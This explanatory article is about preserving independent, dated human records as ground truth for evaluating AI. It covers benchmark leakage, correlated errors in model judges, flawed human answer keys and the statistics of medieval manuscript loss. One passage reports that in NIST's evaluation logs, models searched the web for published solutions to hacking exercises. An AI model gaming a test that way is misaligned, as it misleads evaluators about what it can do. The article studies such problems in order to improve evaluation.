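# Preserving independent human records as ground truth for evaluating AI

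## What a human record contributes to testing an AI system

Testing whether an AI system answers correctly requires the correct answers, or some way of recognising them. Researchers call these answers the ground truth. Much of it has come from people, in the form of teachers' exam keys, radiologists' readings of X-rays, newspaper reports, court files and laboratory notebooks. Preserving independent human records means keeping such material available, dated and unaltered, so that people can check AI systems against records those systems did not help produce. The subject belongs partly to machine learning, where test answers tend to end up in the training data of the model being tested, and partly to the much older work of libraries and archives.

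### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. It contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, pre-training, developers collect text from across the internet, have the program predict the next word of each passage, and adjust the weights whenever the prediction is off. After the words "Paris is the capital of", a trained model gives "France" a high probability because enough people had written that fact down, not because anyone entered it by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions and the duration of pre-training at weeks or months.

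Pre-training produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In post-training, developers make the model more useful by giving it sample answers to imitate and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Some sample answers come from other models. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so two models from different companies may have more in common than people would expect. Many finished products can also search the web, so an answer may come from the model's weights or from a page the system just fetched.

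A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, includes one with the line "Jerica is twice Louis' age." If the rest of the problem gave Louis's age as 14 and asked for Jerica's, the answer key would hold 28. A program would compare the model's final number with the key, and the model's score would be the percentage of problems on which the two agree. MMLU works the same way with thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of school and professional subjects. HumanEval consists of short programming problems, and its scoring program runs the model's code to see whether it works. Tests like these cost little to repeat, which explains much of their popularity. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends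 them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every evaluation purpose.

Here, an audit means checking what a particular system said or did against outside evidence. One of the largest so far is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers by four AI assistants. The questions were ordinary ones about the news, such as "Can Trump run for a third term?", an example given by the German broadcaster DW. Almost half the answers had at least one significant problem, and a fifth had major accuracy problems. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each answered "Francis" when at least one of the participating newsrooms asked "Who is the Pope?", although Francis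 had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

The Pope question would make a poor benchmark item, because an answer key from a year earlier would have listed "Francis" as correct. The journalists could catch the error because they had evidence of who was Pope on the day they asked.

### Where ground truth comes from

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the term "ground truth" to remote sensing in the 1960s, where it meant a measurement made on the ground to check an interpretation of an image from above. In AI it has come to mean the answers or records used to judge a system's output. Those answers or records are not necessarily true. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a strictly operational usage in which ground truth is whatever the people labelling the data put down.

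The ground truth for testing an AI system sometimes comes from an instrument or a simple count. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) advises that for an objective feature, such as the number of messages in a conversation, a direct measurement or one careful person is enough. Subjective features need several raters, who ideally work without seeing the output of the tool they are checking. Specialised tasks need experts, while some other tasks need a very large number of ordinary people. For example, about 49,000 workers in 167 countries labelled the photographs in ImageNet, a collection that shaped a decade of image recognition.

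Published findings can also serve as ground truth. The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims that it had investigated, and several models repeated misinformation both before and after its articles appeared. A correct human account on the open web lets others see that a chatbot's answer is wrong, though it evidently does not guarantee a correct answer. Later events also provide ground truth, and the result of an election cannot leak before the election happens. In mathematics, a proof checker, a program that verifies each step of a formally written proof, can settle correctness with almost no human record, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

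Högberg and her co-authors argue that people construct every one of these through choices that could have gone differently. In one of their cases, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74% accuracy. When the investigators regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and retrained the model, accuracy rose to 92%. Neither set of labels is wrong, and which one to use depends on whether a mission planner choosing a landing site needs the finer distinctions.

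Some answer keys are better than others, because some questions, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous, have a factual answer. A widely used dataset labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide from the Audubon Society, an American conservation organisation. The guide also had a third category, for species of unknown edibility. The dataset's maker put those species in the poisonous class as a precaution, and Högberg and colleagues report that no record survives of which ones they were. Later users therefore cannot distinguish them from the species the guide listed as poisonous. A record that is to serve as ground truth needs its provenance, the documented account of its origin and later history, almost as much as its contents.

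Human judgment is still unreliable. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had a radiologist and two trainees re-read 50 knee X-rays from a public collection whose labels sorted them all into healthy and diseased. The panel classed 23 as indeterminate. But a human record can offer independence, because its errors do not come from the system under test. An answer key that shares the system's errors will mark them as correct.

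The value of a human record depends on the question. It adds little when a proof checker or a thermometer can settle the matter, and human answers are an awkward standard for grading a system that its makers hope will outdo humans. The case for human records is strongest for questions about what people did, saw, wrote or decided, because a system cannot work out something like the minutes of a meeting from first principles, however intelligent it is.

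### Two problems that share the name "contamination"

The first is test leakage, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data or in what the model can look up during the test. This is what AI developers usually mean by data contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common routes. Software that gathers web pages for training may pick up the benchmark's own files, or a blog post that works through the questions. Post-training material may include exercises modelled on the test. Some developers deliberately include test items to improve their leaderboard ranking. Even careful developers have trouble keeping test items out, since people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and other datasets soon after release, as *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out. A model with web access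 can also look up answers it has not memorised. NIST found models doing this in its own evaluation logs, where they searched the internet for published solutions to hacking exercises.

Leakage can also happen by accident and stay hidden. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a case involving a model called Soofi S. Its developers had meant to train on paraphrases of the practice portions of 25 benchmarks, but discovered after publishing their first results that they had contaminated GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They had tracked scores throughout that phase of training, but the paraphrased material raised the GPQA score slowly, and they could not distinguish the increase from real improvement.

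*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) provides more blatant evidence of leaked test items. The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and one test question, then let each model keep writing past its answer. They counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question and reference answer word for word without having been given either. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, answered one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, including the original typo "examble" for "example". Across all its runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers gave leaked items no credit, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models.

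The lower figure is a minimum, because the model might have solved some of those problems legitimately. The leak count is probably a minimum too, because a rule that requires verbatim text would miss paraphrases like those that misled the Soofi S team.

The second problem is AI text in the human record that readers mistake for human writing. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues call this "contamination" in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, and note that developers use the word for an unrelated problem. They are concerned with training, because models that learn repeatedly from model output tend to get worse. For someone testing a model, AI text damages the record that serves as the answer key. Burden and his co-authors note that current methods of detecting AI text do not work very well, and that anyone can easily change a date stamp. A file's apparent date from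 before 2022, when generative AI became widely available, therefore proves little by itself.

The two problems can overlap. A chatbot's paraphrase of a test question, posted on a forum, is an example of both. But solving one doesn't solve the other, and a small benchmark for judging code quality shows why. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how it was built. Senior engineers scored 15 directories of code. The team then tuned a model until its scores came within 0.3 of the engineers' on average, and had the model score the remaining 39.

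Suppose the team now kept all 54 items private and tested only models that had never been exposed to them. There would be no leakage, but 39 of the items would still measure agreement with another model. Where that model had misjudged a piece of code, a tested model that judged it correctly would lose marks.

Wahi is open about this and does not call the scores "expert human labels", so nobody has yet mistaken them for human work. A single person could cause that mistake by copying the scores into a new dataset without the explanation, much as the mushroom dataset left out the doubtful species.

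The remedies can also conflict. Secrecy is the natural defence against leakage, but a secret record has few copies and few readers who might notice that someone has altered it. Publishing many copies openly makes a human record easier to verify and harder to lose, but also makes it likely to end up in the next model's training data.

### The question over ten or fifty years

Shortly before the November 2026 US midterm elections, NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots' answers to questions about voting. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), the researchers rated 13.9% of the answers on practical matters as outdated or inaccurate, though OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

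Anyone auditing that answer in 2026 can check it against the state's own notice. By 2076, the notice may have vanished along with the website that carried it, leaving a handful of voter guides, including some that a chatbot wrote with the wrong date in them. A model that learned the wrong date from those guides would agree with them, so checking its answer against them could miss the error.

To check an AI system against human-made records in ten or fifty years, people will need records that have lasted. They will also need good grounds for believing the date, wording and human authorship of those records when they can no longer ask the people involved. Finally, they will need permission to use the records, and enough of them for a meaningful test.

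AI research has little experience with that timescale. HumanEval appeared in 2021, and within about five years a base model could recite nearly all of it. For longer periods, the evidence comes from people and institutions that preserved writing for centuries, such as monasteries that copied books, rulers and patrons who paid for translations, and archives that kept charters and accounts. They kept some works and lost many others, and they passed on errors and forgeries along with sound texts. In a fair number of cases, historians can tell why.

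## Why the answer key must not share the model's errors

An answer key with mistakes can make a model look better or worse than it is, depending mostly on whether the model makes the same mistakes.

### One model, two scores

Suppose a model takes a test of 300 four-option questions. It picks the right option on 80% of them, and the answer key lists the right option on 90%. The scoring program only compares the model's answers with the key, so the model's score is the share of questions on which they agree.

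Suppose the errors are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to slip where the key is wrong than anywhere else. Model and key are then both right on 0.80 × 0.90 = 72% of the questions and both wrong on 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%. Each question has three wrong options, so if wrong answers spread evenly over them, the two wrong choices coincide a third of the time. The score is

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 × 1/3 ≈ 73%.

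Now suppose a closely related model generated the key, and the model being tested makes every mistake in the key plus an equal number of its own. Its answers match the key on the 80% of questions where both are right and the 10% where both are wrong in the same way, so it scores 90%.

| Result on 300 questions | Independent errors | Model shares all the key's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 216 | 240 |
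| Model right, key wrong | 24 | 0 |
| Model wrong, key right | 54 | 30 |
| Both wrong, same option | 2 | 30 |
| Both wrong, different options | 4 | 0 |
| Score | 73% | 90% |

The model's true accuracy is 80% in both columns, so both scores are wrong, but an auditor can correct the 73%. If the auditor rechecks a sample of the key and finds that it is 90% accurate, they can solve score = 0.90*a* + 0.10(1 − *a*)/3 for the model's accuracy, *a*. A score of 72.7% gives 80%. The same correction applied to the 90% score gives 100%, so the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model makes no errors.

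Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. A second model that is right 90% of the time, with errors independent of the key's, would score 81%, nine points below the first model, which makes twice as many mistakes.

Independence also makes a faulty key easier to correct. With independent errors, 28 of the key's 30 mistakes show up as disagreements with the model, and a person who reviewed all 82 disagreements would find them. With shared errors, there are only 30 disagreements, all caused by mistakes in the model's answers, so reviewing them would not reveal any of the key's mistakes.

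### Ten sources that count as fewer than two

An obvious remedy is to average the answers of several sources. How much this helps depends on the correlation between their errors, usually written ρ. It is 0 when one source's mistakes don't help predict another's, and 1 when all the sources are wrong on the same questions.

If *n* sources have errors of equal variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. Independent sources would give σ²/*n*. The correlated group is therefore worth as much as a smaller number of independent sources:

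effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Ten sources whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as only about 1.8 independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation, which is 2 here. Editors of ancient texts have the same problem when their manuscripts all descend from one faulty copy.

The formula comes from Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, and researchers now apply it to language models used as judges, which grade other models' answers or label data. It is a guide more than an exact count. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes averages of standardised errors, so it does not translate directly into the accuracy of a majority vote.

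Asking one model to rate the same item repeatedly adds very little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten such ratings were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the most self-consistent model, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

Different models do somewhat better. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project that labels products for online shops, used 21 judge configurations, several built on models from the same family. The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 together counted as about 2.6 independent judges. The panel still beat every individual judge. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, a panel of nine judges from seven model families did not do meaningfully better than its best member.

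### How often language models make the same mistake

The largest direct comparison of models' errors is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options, random choice would produce a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

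Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more of their mistakes in common. So did more accurate models, even when company and architecture differed, so better models may not make better independent judges. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

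Some of this agreement arises because test writers choose wrong options to be tempting, and a tempting option attracts unrelated models just as it attracts unrelated students. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline, estimating for each question how often the wrong answers of other models coincide. But whatever the reason for the agreement, a model that gives the same wrong answer as the answer key is marked correct.

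The 60% figure also doesn't show how often two models are wrong on the same question, so an auditor needs the correlation ρ as well. Suppose a model from another family writes the key for the 300-question test. This example uses ρ = 0.34 from SynthAVE and the 60% from Helm, although the two figures come from different tasks. The model and the key are now both wrong on about 6% of the questions instead of 2%, and the score is 80%. That matches the model's true accuracy only because inflation from shared errors happens to cancel the penalty from the key's other mistakes. An auditor who corrected for the key's known error rate in the usual way would get 88%.

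Kim and colleagues found this kind of distortion when they used the most accurate model from each company to judge the rest. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, and it often overrated models from its own company by even more. It underrated stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. A model judge is therefore least useful for the newest and strongest systems, which are presumably the ones people most want to test.

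### Human keys are wrong too

The main objection to relying on human answer keys is that they are often bad. If experts make many mistakes and disagree with one another, perhaps a strong model would write a better key, even if that key shared errors with the model being evaluated.

Plenty of evidence supports the premise. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU with more than 12,000 questions. All 37 failed the same 160 questions. On one of these, they all chose the same option that the test marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of them did. Random choice would have put only about 23% of the models on the most popular wrong option. In at least some of these cases, the test was at fault and the models had agreed on a better answer. The knee X-rays that the radiology panel could not classify point to a different problem, in which a key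 gives a definite answer that the evidence doesn't support.

The MMLU-Pro case also shows why the objection doesn't favour a model-written key. The models' disagreement with the key exposed the flaw. If one of those models had written the key, the question would have looked fine. That would have done no harm where the models were right, but it would also have hidden any mistake they all made.

A more serious difficulty is that a key written by a person isn't necessarily independent of the model. Language models learn from human writing, so a misconception that is common in textbooks can end up in both the model and a key written by someone who read the same textbooks. For such a question, the right-hand column of the table also applies to a human key. It helps to base the key on evidence closer to the fact, such as the election office's own notice instead of a voter guide that many websites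 have copied.

Expert disagreement is hardest to deal with where nobody can look up the answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried to build an answer key for one such subject, the quality of AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals and recruited ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, with 90 minutes for 15 proposals, then discussed their differences in pairs and revised their scores.

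At first, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that researchers made after discussion and reported strong confidence in. They then required a gap of at least two points between the scores and capped how often a proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the answer key 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and almost all the others scored within the range expected from guessing.

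These numbers deserve some caution. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. The 77% comes partly from combining different people's scores. Where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that researchers or models had the resources to form a considered opinion, and six minutes per proposal is not long. All ten researchers also came from two organisations in the same field, so their errors may be correlated too.

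If each pair has a right answer, and researchers miss it independently and equally often, 77% agreement implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time. A flawless judge would then also score about 87%, and a higher score would suggest that a model had learned the researchers' habits. But some pairs may not have a right answer. From the transcripts, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to someone misreading a proposal, which is an error. They attribute another 21% to researchers weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently, and in those cases the answer key records a preference.

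The models that scored near chance included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which Baig and colleagues place among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Doing well on those tests therefore doesn't seem to mean that a model can predict the researchers' preferences. But a low score doesn't show whether the model or the researchers have better judgment, because a model with excellent but unusual taste could get the same score as one with poor taste.

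An experiment can sometimes determine which answer is right. *TasteVal* (2026) also measures research judgment, but scores it by the results of experiments that the participant designs. At least two human experts attempted each task with the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models. The best human attempt served as a standard for comparison, not as an answer key. The two benchmarks test different things, since choosing between written proposals is not the same as running a project.

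### Where a proof or a measurement decides

Mathematics has gone furthest in doing without a human answer key. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a problem Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. As Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains, both are calculated by choosing one number from each row without using a column twice, multiplying the chosen numbers, and adding or subtracting the products for every possible choice. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but Valiant conjectured that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. Both companies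 also supplied formal versions of their proofs for a computer to check.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model wrote a 70-page paper and 324 files of code, about 73,000 lines, for the proof checker Lean. No human proof existed to serve as an answer key. Because Lean has checked every step, it doesn't matter that an AI wrote the proof. Nor does it matter that OpenAI's model may have had similar training, since no one is using agreement between the two models' results as evidence that the proof is correct.

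People still have to confirm that the formal theorem is the one they care about. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the two proofs, mentions a detail that shows what this involves. In number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, plus and minus are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A theorem that the permanent is hard to compute in every number system would therefore be false, and mathematicians use a different formula for that case. Someone comparing the formal statement with the conjecture has to know this, but the comparison is a much smaller job than checking 73,000 lines.

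A growing range of questions can be checked without using human opinion as the answer key. Translating mathematics into Lean used to take much expert labour. Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog Computational Complexity (2026) that by September 2026 AI could generate the Lean code, and that Anthropic's complete formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem "hardly caused a stir". Software can also be checked by running its tests, and laboratory results by repeating the experiments.

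Other questions are about events or decisions that can't be repeated. A ship's logbook may record the air pressure off Iceland one morning in 1890, which no instrument can measure now. A letter or a parish register may be the only evidence that something happened. Law depends on records in a stronger sense, because a court's written judgment is, for most purposes, the decision itself. And if the question is what the residents of a town want done with a disused railway, there is nothing more fundamental to check their answers against.

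Research judgment falls in between. An experiment can show whether an idea worked, but which problems deserve the effort depends partly on what people value. Few experiments can settle that, and some results would arrive too late to help with the choice.

### Grading a model that knows more than the people who wrote the key

A model can be more accurate than its answer key, and the key will still rank it correctly if their errors are independent. Against the 90% key of the earlier example, a model that is right 92% of the time would score 83.1% on average, one that is right 95% of the time would score 85.7%, and a perfect model would score 90%. These scores are all too low, but they are in the right order. Telling the 92% and 95% models apart takes a few thousand questions, because on 300 questions chance alone typically moves a score by about two points.

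An answer key can misrank models if its mistakes are ones that models tend to learn. On difficult questions, the people who wrote the key may share a common misconception, and a model that repeats it will then score higher than one that answers correctly. Adding more questions of the same kind won't help. People have to re-examine the questions where the models and the key disagree and look for outside evidence. A strong model can help by pointing to documents or calculations that a person can check, even if that person hadn't thought of them.

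Human judgment also remains informative where people know best what they need. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Those models very likely know more facts than anyone at Epoch, but the staff could still recognise work they couldn't use.

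A human answer key also doesn't have to cover a whole test. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring each judge's errors on each model against ground truth, so a team could let a model grade 10,000 answers and check a random few hundred against human evidence. If a model's true accuracy were 80%, an estimate from 300 such answers would usually fall within five percentage points of it, regardless of how the model judge graded the other 9,700. A fairly small set of trustworthy human records can therefore support a much larger evaluation, provided it covers the right questions and someone has kept it.

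## What makes written works survive or disappear

A written work is lost only when no copy remains. Before printing spread through Europe in the later fifteenth century, a story about King Arthur existed only in people's memories and in handwritten copies, which disappeared for many ordinary reasons. Parchment is tough, so owners cut up old books to make small boxes, tailors' measures and wrapping for meat, and bookbinders used strips of it to strengthen spines. Someone used a piece of one Norse collection to stiffen a bishop's mitre.

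Historians can roughly estimate how many copies of medieval books disappeared by checking which books listed in medieval library catalogues still exist. For the Holy Roman Empire, about 7% of ordinary manuscripts and 20% of expensive ones survive. But most of these catalogues come from institutions that looked after their books, and cataloguers often left out the cheap ones. Catalogues are even less useful for estimating how many works were lost, since a work can vanish without ever being listed.

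### Estimating the number of lost works

Ecologists can estimate how many species a survey missed from the number seen only once or twice. *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp et al., 2022) applied this method to medieval tales of knights and heroes in six languages, counting each work as a species and each surviving document, whether a whole book or a scrap, as a sighting. It found 799 works in 3,648 documents, with 326 of the works surviving in one document and 143 in two.

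Their main formula is called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, a co-author of the study:

missing works ≈ (works in one document)² / (2 × works in two documents) = 326² / (2 × 143) ≈ 372

That makes about 1,171 works originally, of which 68% survive. The uncertainty range runs from 63% to 74%.

The formula can be derived by assuming that every rare work had the same expected number of surviving copies, *m*, and that the actual number varied by chance. The shares of these works with no, one and two surviving copies would then be e^(−*m*), *m*e^(−*m*) and ½*m*²e^(−*m*). Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives the first, so the number of lost works can be estimated from the numbers that survive in one and two copies. If some works had better prospects than others, this calculation underestimates the losses. The 372 missing works are therefore a minimum, and at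 most 68% of works survived.

A related calculation estimates how many more documents researchers would have to find before all the missing works turned up. It implies that there were originally about 40,600 documents, of which 9% survive. This survival rate is also an upper limit, and it is reassuringly close to the 7% from the catalogues.

Misidentified fragments can cause an error in the opposite direction. *Saved in translation?* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2026) points out that two fragments of the same romance can look like two different works with one copy each, which raises the estimate of missing works. The 68% is therefore a true upper limit only if scholars have sorted the fragments correctly.

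### Why the spread of copies matters

The six languages had very different fortunes.

| Language | Surviving works | Surviving documents | Works in one document | Works in two | Estimated share of works surviving | Estimated share of documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 176 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 167 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 1,473 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
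| Icelandic | 117 | 295 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 1,088 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 449 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |

English and Irish works survive in about the same number of documents, 2.6 and 2.4 on average. But well over half of the English works survive in only one document, compared with little more than a third of the Irish ones, so the Chao1 estimator gives about 110 missing English works and only 44 missing Irish ones. The English estimate is fragile because it depends on the eight works that survive in exactly two documents. If second copies turned up for two of the 42 single-document works, the estimated share of English works that survive would rise from 39% to 46%, still far below the Irish share.

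Part of the explanation is that a larger share of English documents disappeared. More surprisingly, a much smaller share of French works survived than of Irish works, even though French works have 6.6 surviving documents on average, nearly three times as many as Irish works. Kestemont and his co-authors attribute this partly to evenness, meaning how equally the copies were spread across the works. French literature had some very popular romances and many works with very few copies, while Irish and Icelandic copies were spread more equally.

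The way copies are distributed among works can greatly affect how many works survive. If two literatures each have ten works and 100 copies, and every copy has a 10% chance of surviving, each literature will keep about ten copies on average. In the first, every work has ten copies, so each work has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of leaving at least one, and six or seven works survive on average. In the second, one work has 91 copies and the other nine have one each. The popular work is practically certain to survive, but on average only about one of the others does, so the first literature keeps more than three times as many works.

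It is less clear why Irish and Icelandic copies were spread more evenly. Kestemont and colleagues note that island ecosystems also tend to have more even numbers of each species. In their simulations of people copying cultural traits from those they were connected to, populations with fewer connections per person ended up with a more even mix. This result is suggestive, but they did not test it against medieval data, because nobody has good figures for how many people could read or how they were connected.

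### Copying in a race with loss

Chao1 starts from the copies that exist today and does not account for when scribes made them. *On the transmission of texts* (Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau, 2026) simulates copying and loss over time. A work begins as a single manuscript, the author's own. Each year, every existing copy has a small chance of being copied and a small chance of disappearing. Mathematicians call this a birth-and-death process. Copying and loss continue for 250 years. Then copying stops, as it largely did after printing arrived, and loss continues for another 250 years.

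Camps and his co-authors looked for the copy and loss rates that best reproduced three things scholars know about French chivalric tales: the number of surviving copies per work, the age gap between the oldest and youngest copies, and the shapes of the family trees that editors have reconstructed for the manuscripts. They did this for three simplified histories. In the first, the rates stay constant. In the second, a work is most popular when new, and copying gradually falls to zero. In the third, a catastrophe halfway through the copying period destroys half of all copies.

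| | Constant rates | Fading popularity | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a copy is copied | 3.2% | 2.2% on average | 2.9% |
| Yearly chance that a copy disappears | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Works surviving after 500 years | 42% | 66% | 48% |
| Manuscripts surviving after 500 years | 1.4% | 4.4% | 3.3% |

These results are the basis for the paper's main estimates that up to 60% of texts and more than 95% of manuscripts may have disappeared. Popular Science reported these figures correctly in *60% of medieval knight tales lost to time*. A higher figure in circulation, 99% of manuscripts, comes from an earlier version of the paper, Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau's preprint *On the Transmission of Texts* (2025). That version considered only constant rates and fitted them less formally.

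The published paper also gives the half-life of a manuscript, the time in which half the copies disappear, as 22 to 33 years. This appears to be a mistake, because the loss rates in the table imply 50 to 77 years. Using a base-10 logarithm in the formula instead of a natural one produces the printed values. With a half-life of 22 years, only about one manuscript in 2,600 would have survived the 250 years without copying, far too few to match the paper's own survival figures.

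In all three histories, scribes copied manuscripts more than twice as fast as manuscripts disappeared. With constant rates, most works still vanished, because each began with a single copy that could disappear before anyone copied it. Half of the works that vanished did so within about 40 years. In the model, each copy starts its own independent line of descent, so a work that began with three copies would vanish only if all three lines died out. If each line has a 58% chance of dying out, the chance of losing the work is 0.58³, or about 20%.

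Works survive most often in the history with fading popularity, partly because copying is fastest when a work is new and most vulnerable, and partly because the loss rate is lower. Some medieval authors seem to have understood the advantage of early copies. Hildegard of Bingen and Christine de Pizan supervised workshops that copied their writings, or even did some of the copying themselves.

Camps and colleagues also used their simulations to test Chao1, since the true number of lost works in a simulation is known. With constant rates, Chao1 estimated that 87% of works had survived when only 42% had, so the ceiling it gives can be far above the true survival rate. This doesn't justify halving the earlier 68%, because the simulated literatures contain hardly any runaway successes, whereas a few real romances exist in very large numbers of copies. Something made popular works more popular still,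 and a model in which every manuscript has the same chances leaves that out.

### Copies that share one fate

The model treats each manuscript's loss as unrelated to the others. Historians had already objected to that assumption in an older dispute. In 2005, the palaeontologist John Cisne treated medieval manuscripts as fossils of an extinct population and fitted a growth equation from biology to four scientific works by Bede, an eighth-century English monk. According to Science News' *Manuscripts as Fossils*, he concluded that a popular medieval text had less than a 7% chance of disappearing. That agreed well with the survival of 32 of Bede's 35 known books.

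Florence Eliza Glaze, a historian of medieval medicine, found Cisne's work exciting but objected that he assumed a constant rate of loss, when destruction tends to come in episodes such as the dissolution of the English monasteries. Cisne agreed. He had chosen Bede's scientific works because they seemed an ideal case, since many kinds of owner had copies and nothing in the content would make them a target. His equations failed on Bede's *Ecclesiastical History*, which belonged mainly to monasteries.

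Georges Declercq (2005) went further in his *Comment on "How Science Survived"*, arguing that Cisne had badly underestimated the losses. Cisne's figures implied just under 300 ninth-century copies of Bede's textbook on calculating dates. But Charlemagne had put that subject on the curriculum, and his empire alone had 180 cathedrals and 700 monasteries, many with more than one copy. Declercq also pointed out that losses fell unevenly on libraries. At St Donatian's in Bruges, one book survives from a list of 109. Scholars can still identify more than 6,000 medieval books from about 500 British libraries, but nearly half come from just 14 of them, and more than 400 of the libraries are represented by ten books or fewer. Library size can hardly explain a pattern that extreme, although some of the 14 were no doubt large.

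Suppose half the remaining copies of a work disappear every century, so each copy has a one-in-eight chance of lasting 300 years. If copies are lost independently, the probability of losing all of them in that time is (7/8)², or 77%, for two copies and (7/8)²⁰, or 7%, for twenty. If all twenty are in one building and survive or perish together, the probability is 88%, the same as for a single copy.

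| Arrangement | Average number of copies surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0.125 | 88% |
| Two separate copies | 0.25 | 77% |
| Twenty separate copies | 2.5 | 7% |
| Twenty copies, five in each of four buildings | 2.5 | 59% |
| Twenty copies in one building | 2.5 | 88% |

The average number of surviving copies is the same for all three groups of twenty, so an estimate of how many copies disappear isn't enough to determine how many works do. Similarly, ten judges whose errors are correlated count as fewer than two independent judges.

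Libraries lose books one at a time to damp, theft and borrowing, and many at once to fire or seizure. Suppose a building has a one-in-four chance of lasting 300 years, and if it does, each book inside has an even chance of escaping ordinary losses. A single copy then has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. Twenty copies in that building have a 75% chance of all disappearing, because the building probably won't last. Two copies in two such buildings have a 77% chance of both disappearing, so keeping twenty copies in one building is only slightly safer than keeping one copy in each of two.

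Loss rates also changed over time. The Camps preprint summarises the book historian Eltjo Buringh's estimates that western European libraries lost about 11% of their manuscripts in the ninth century and 32% in each of the fourteenth and fifteenth. Individual institutions lost from 3% to 71% in a century.

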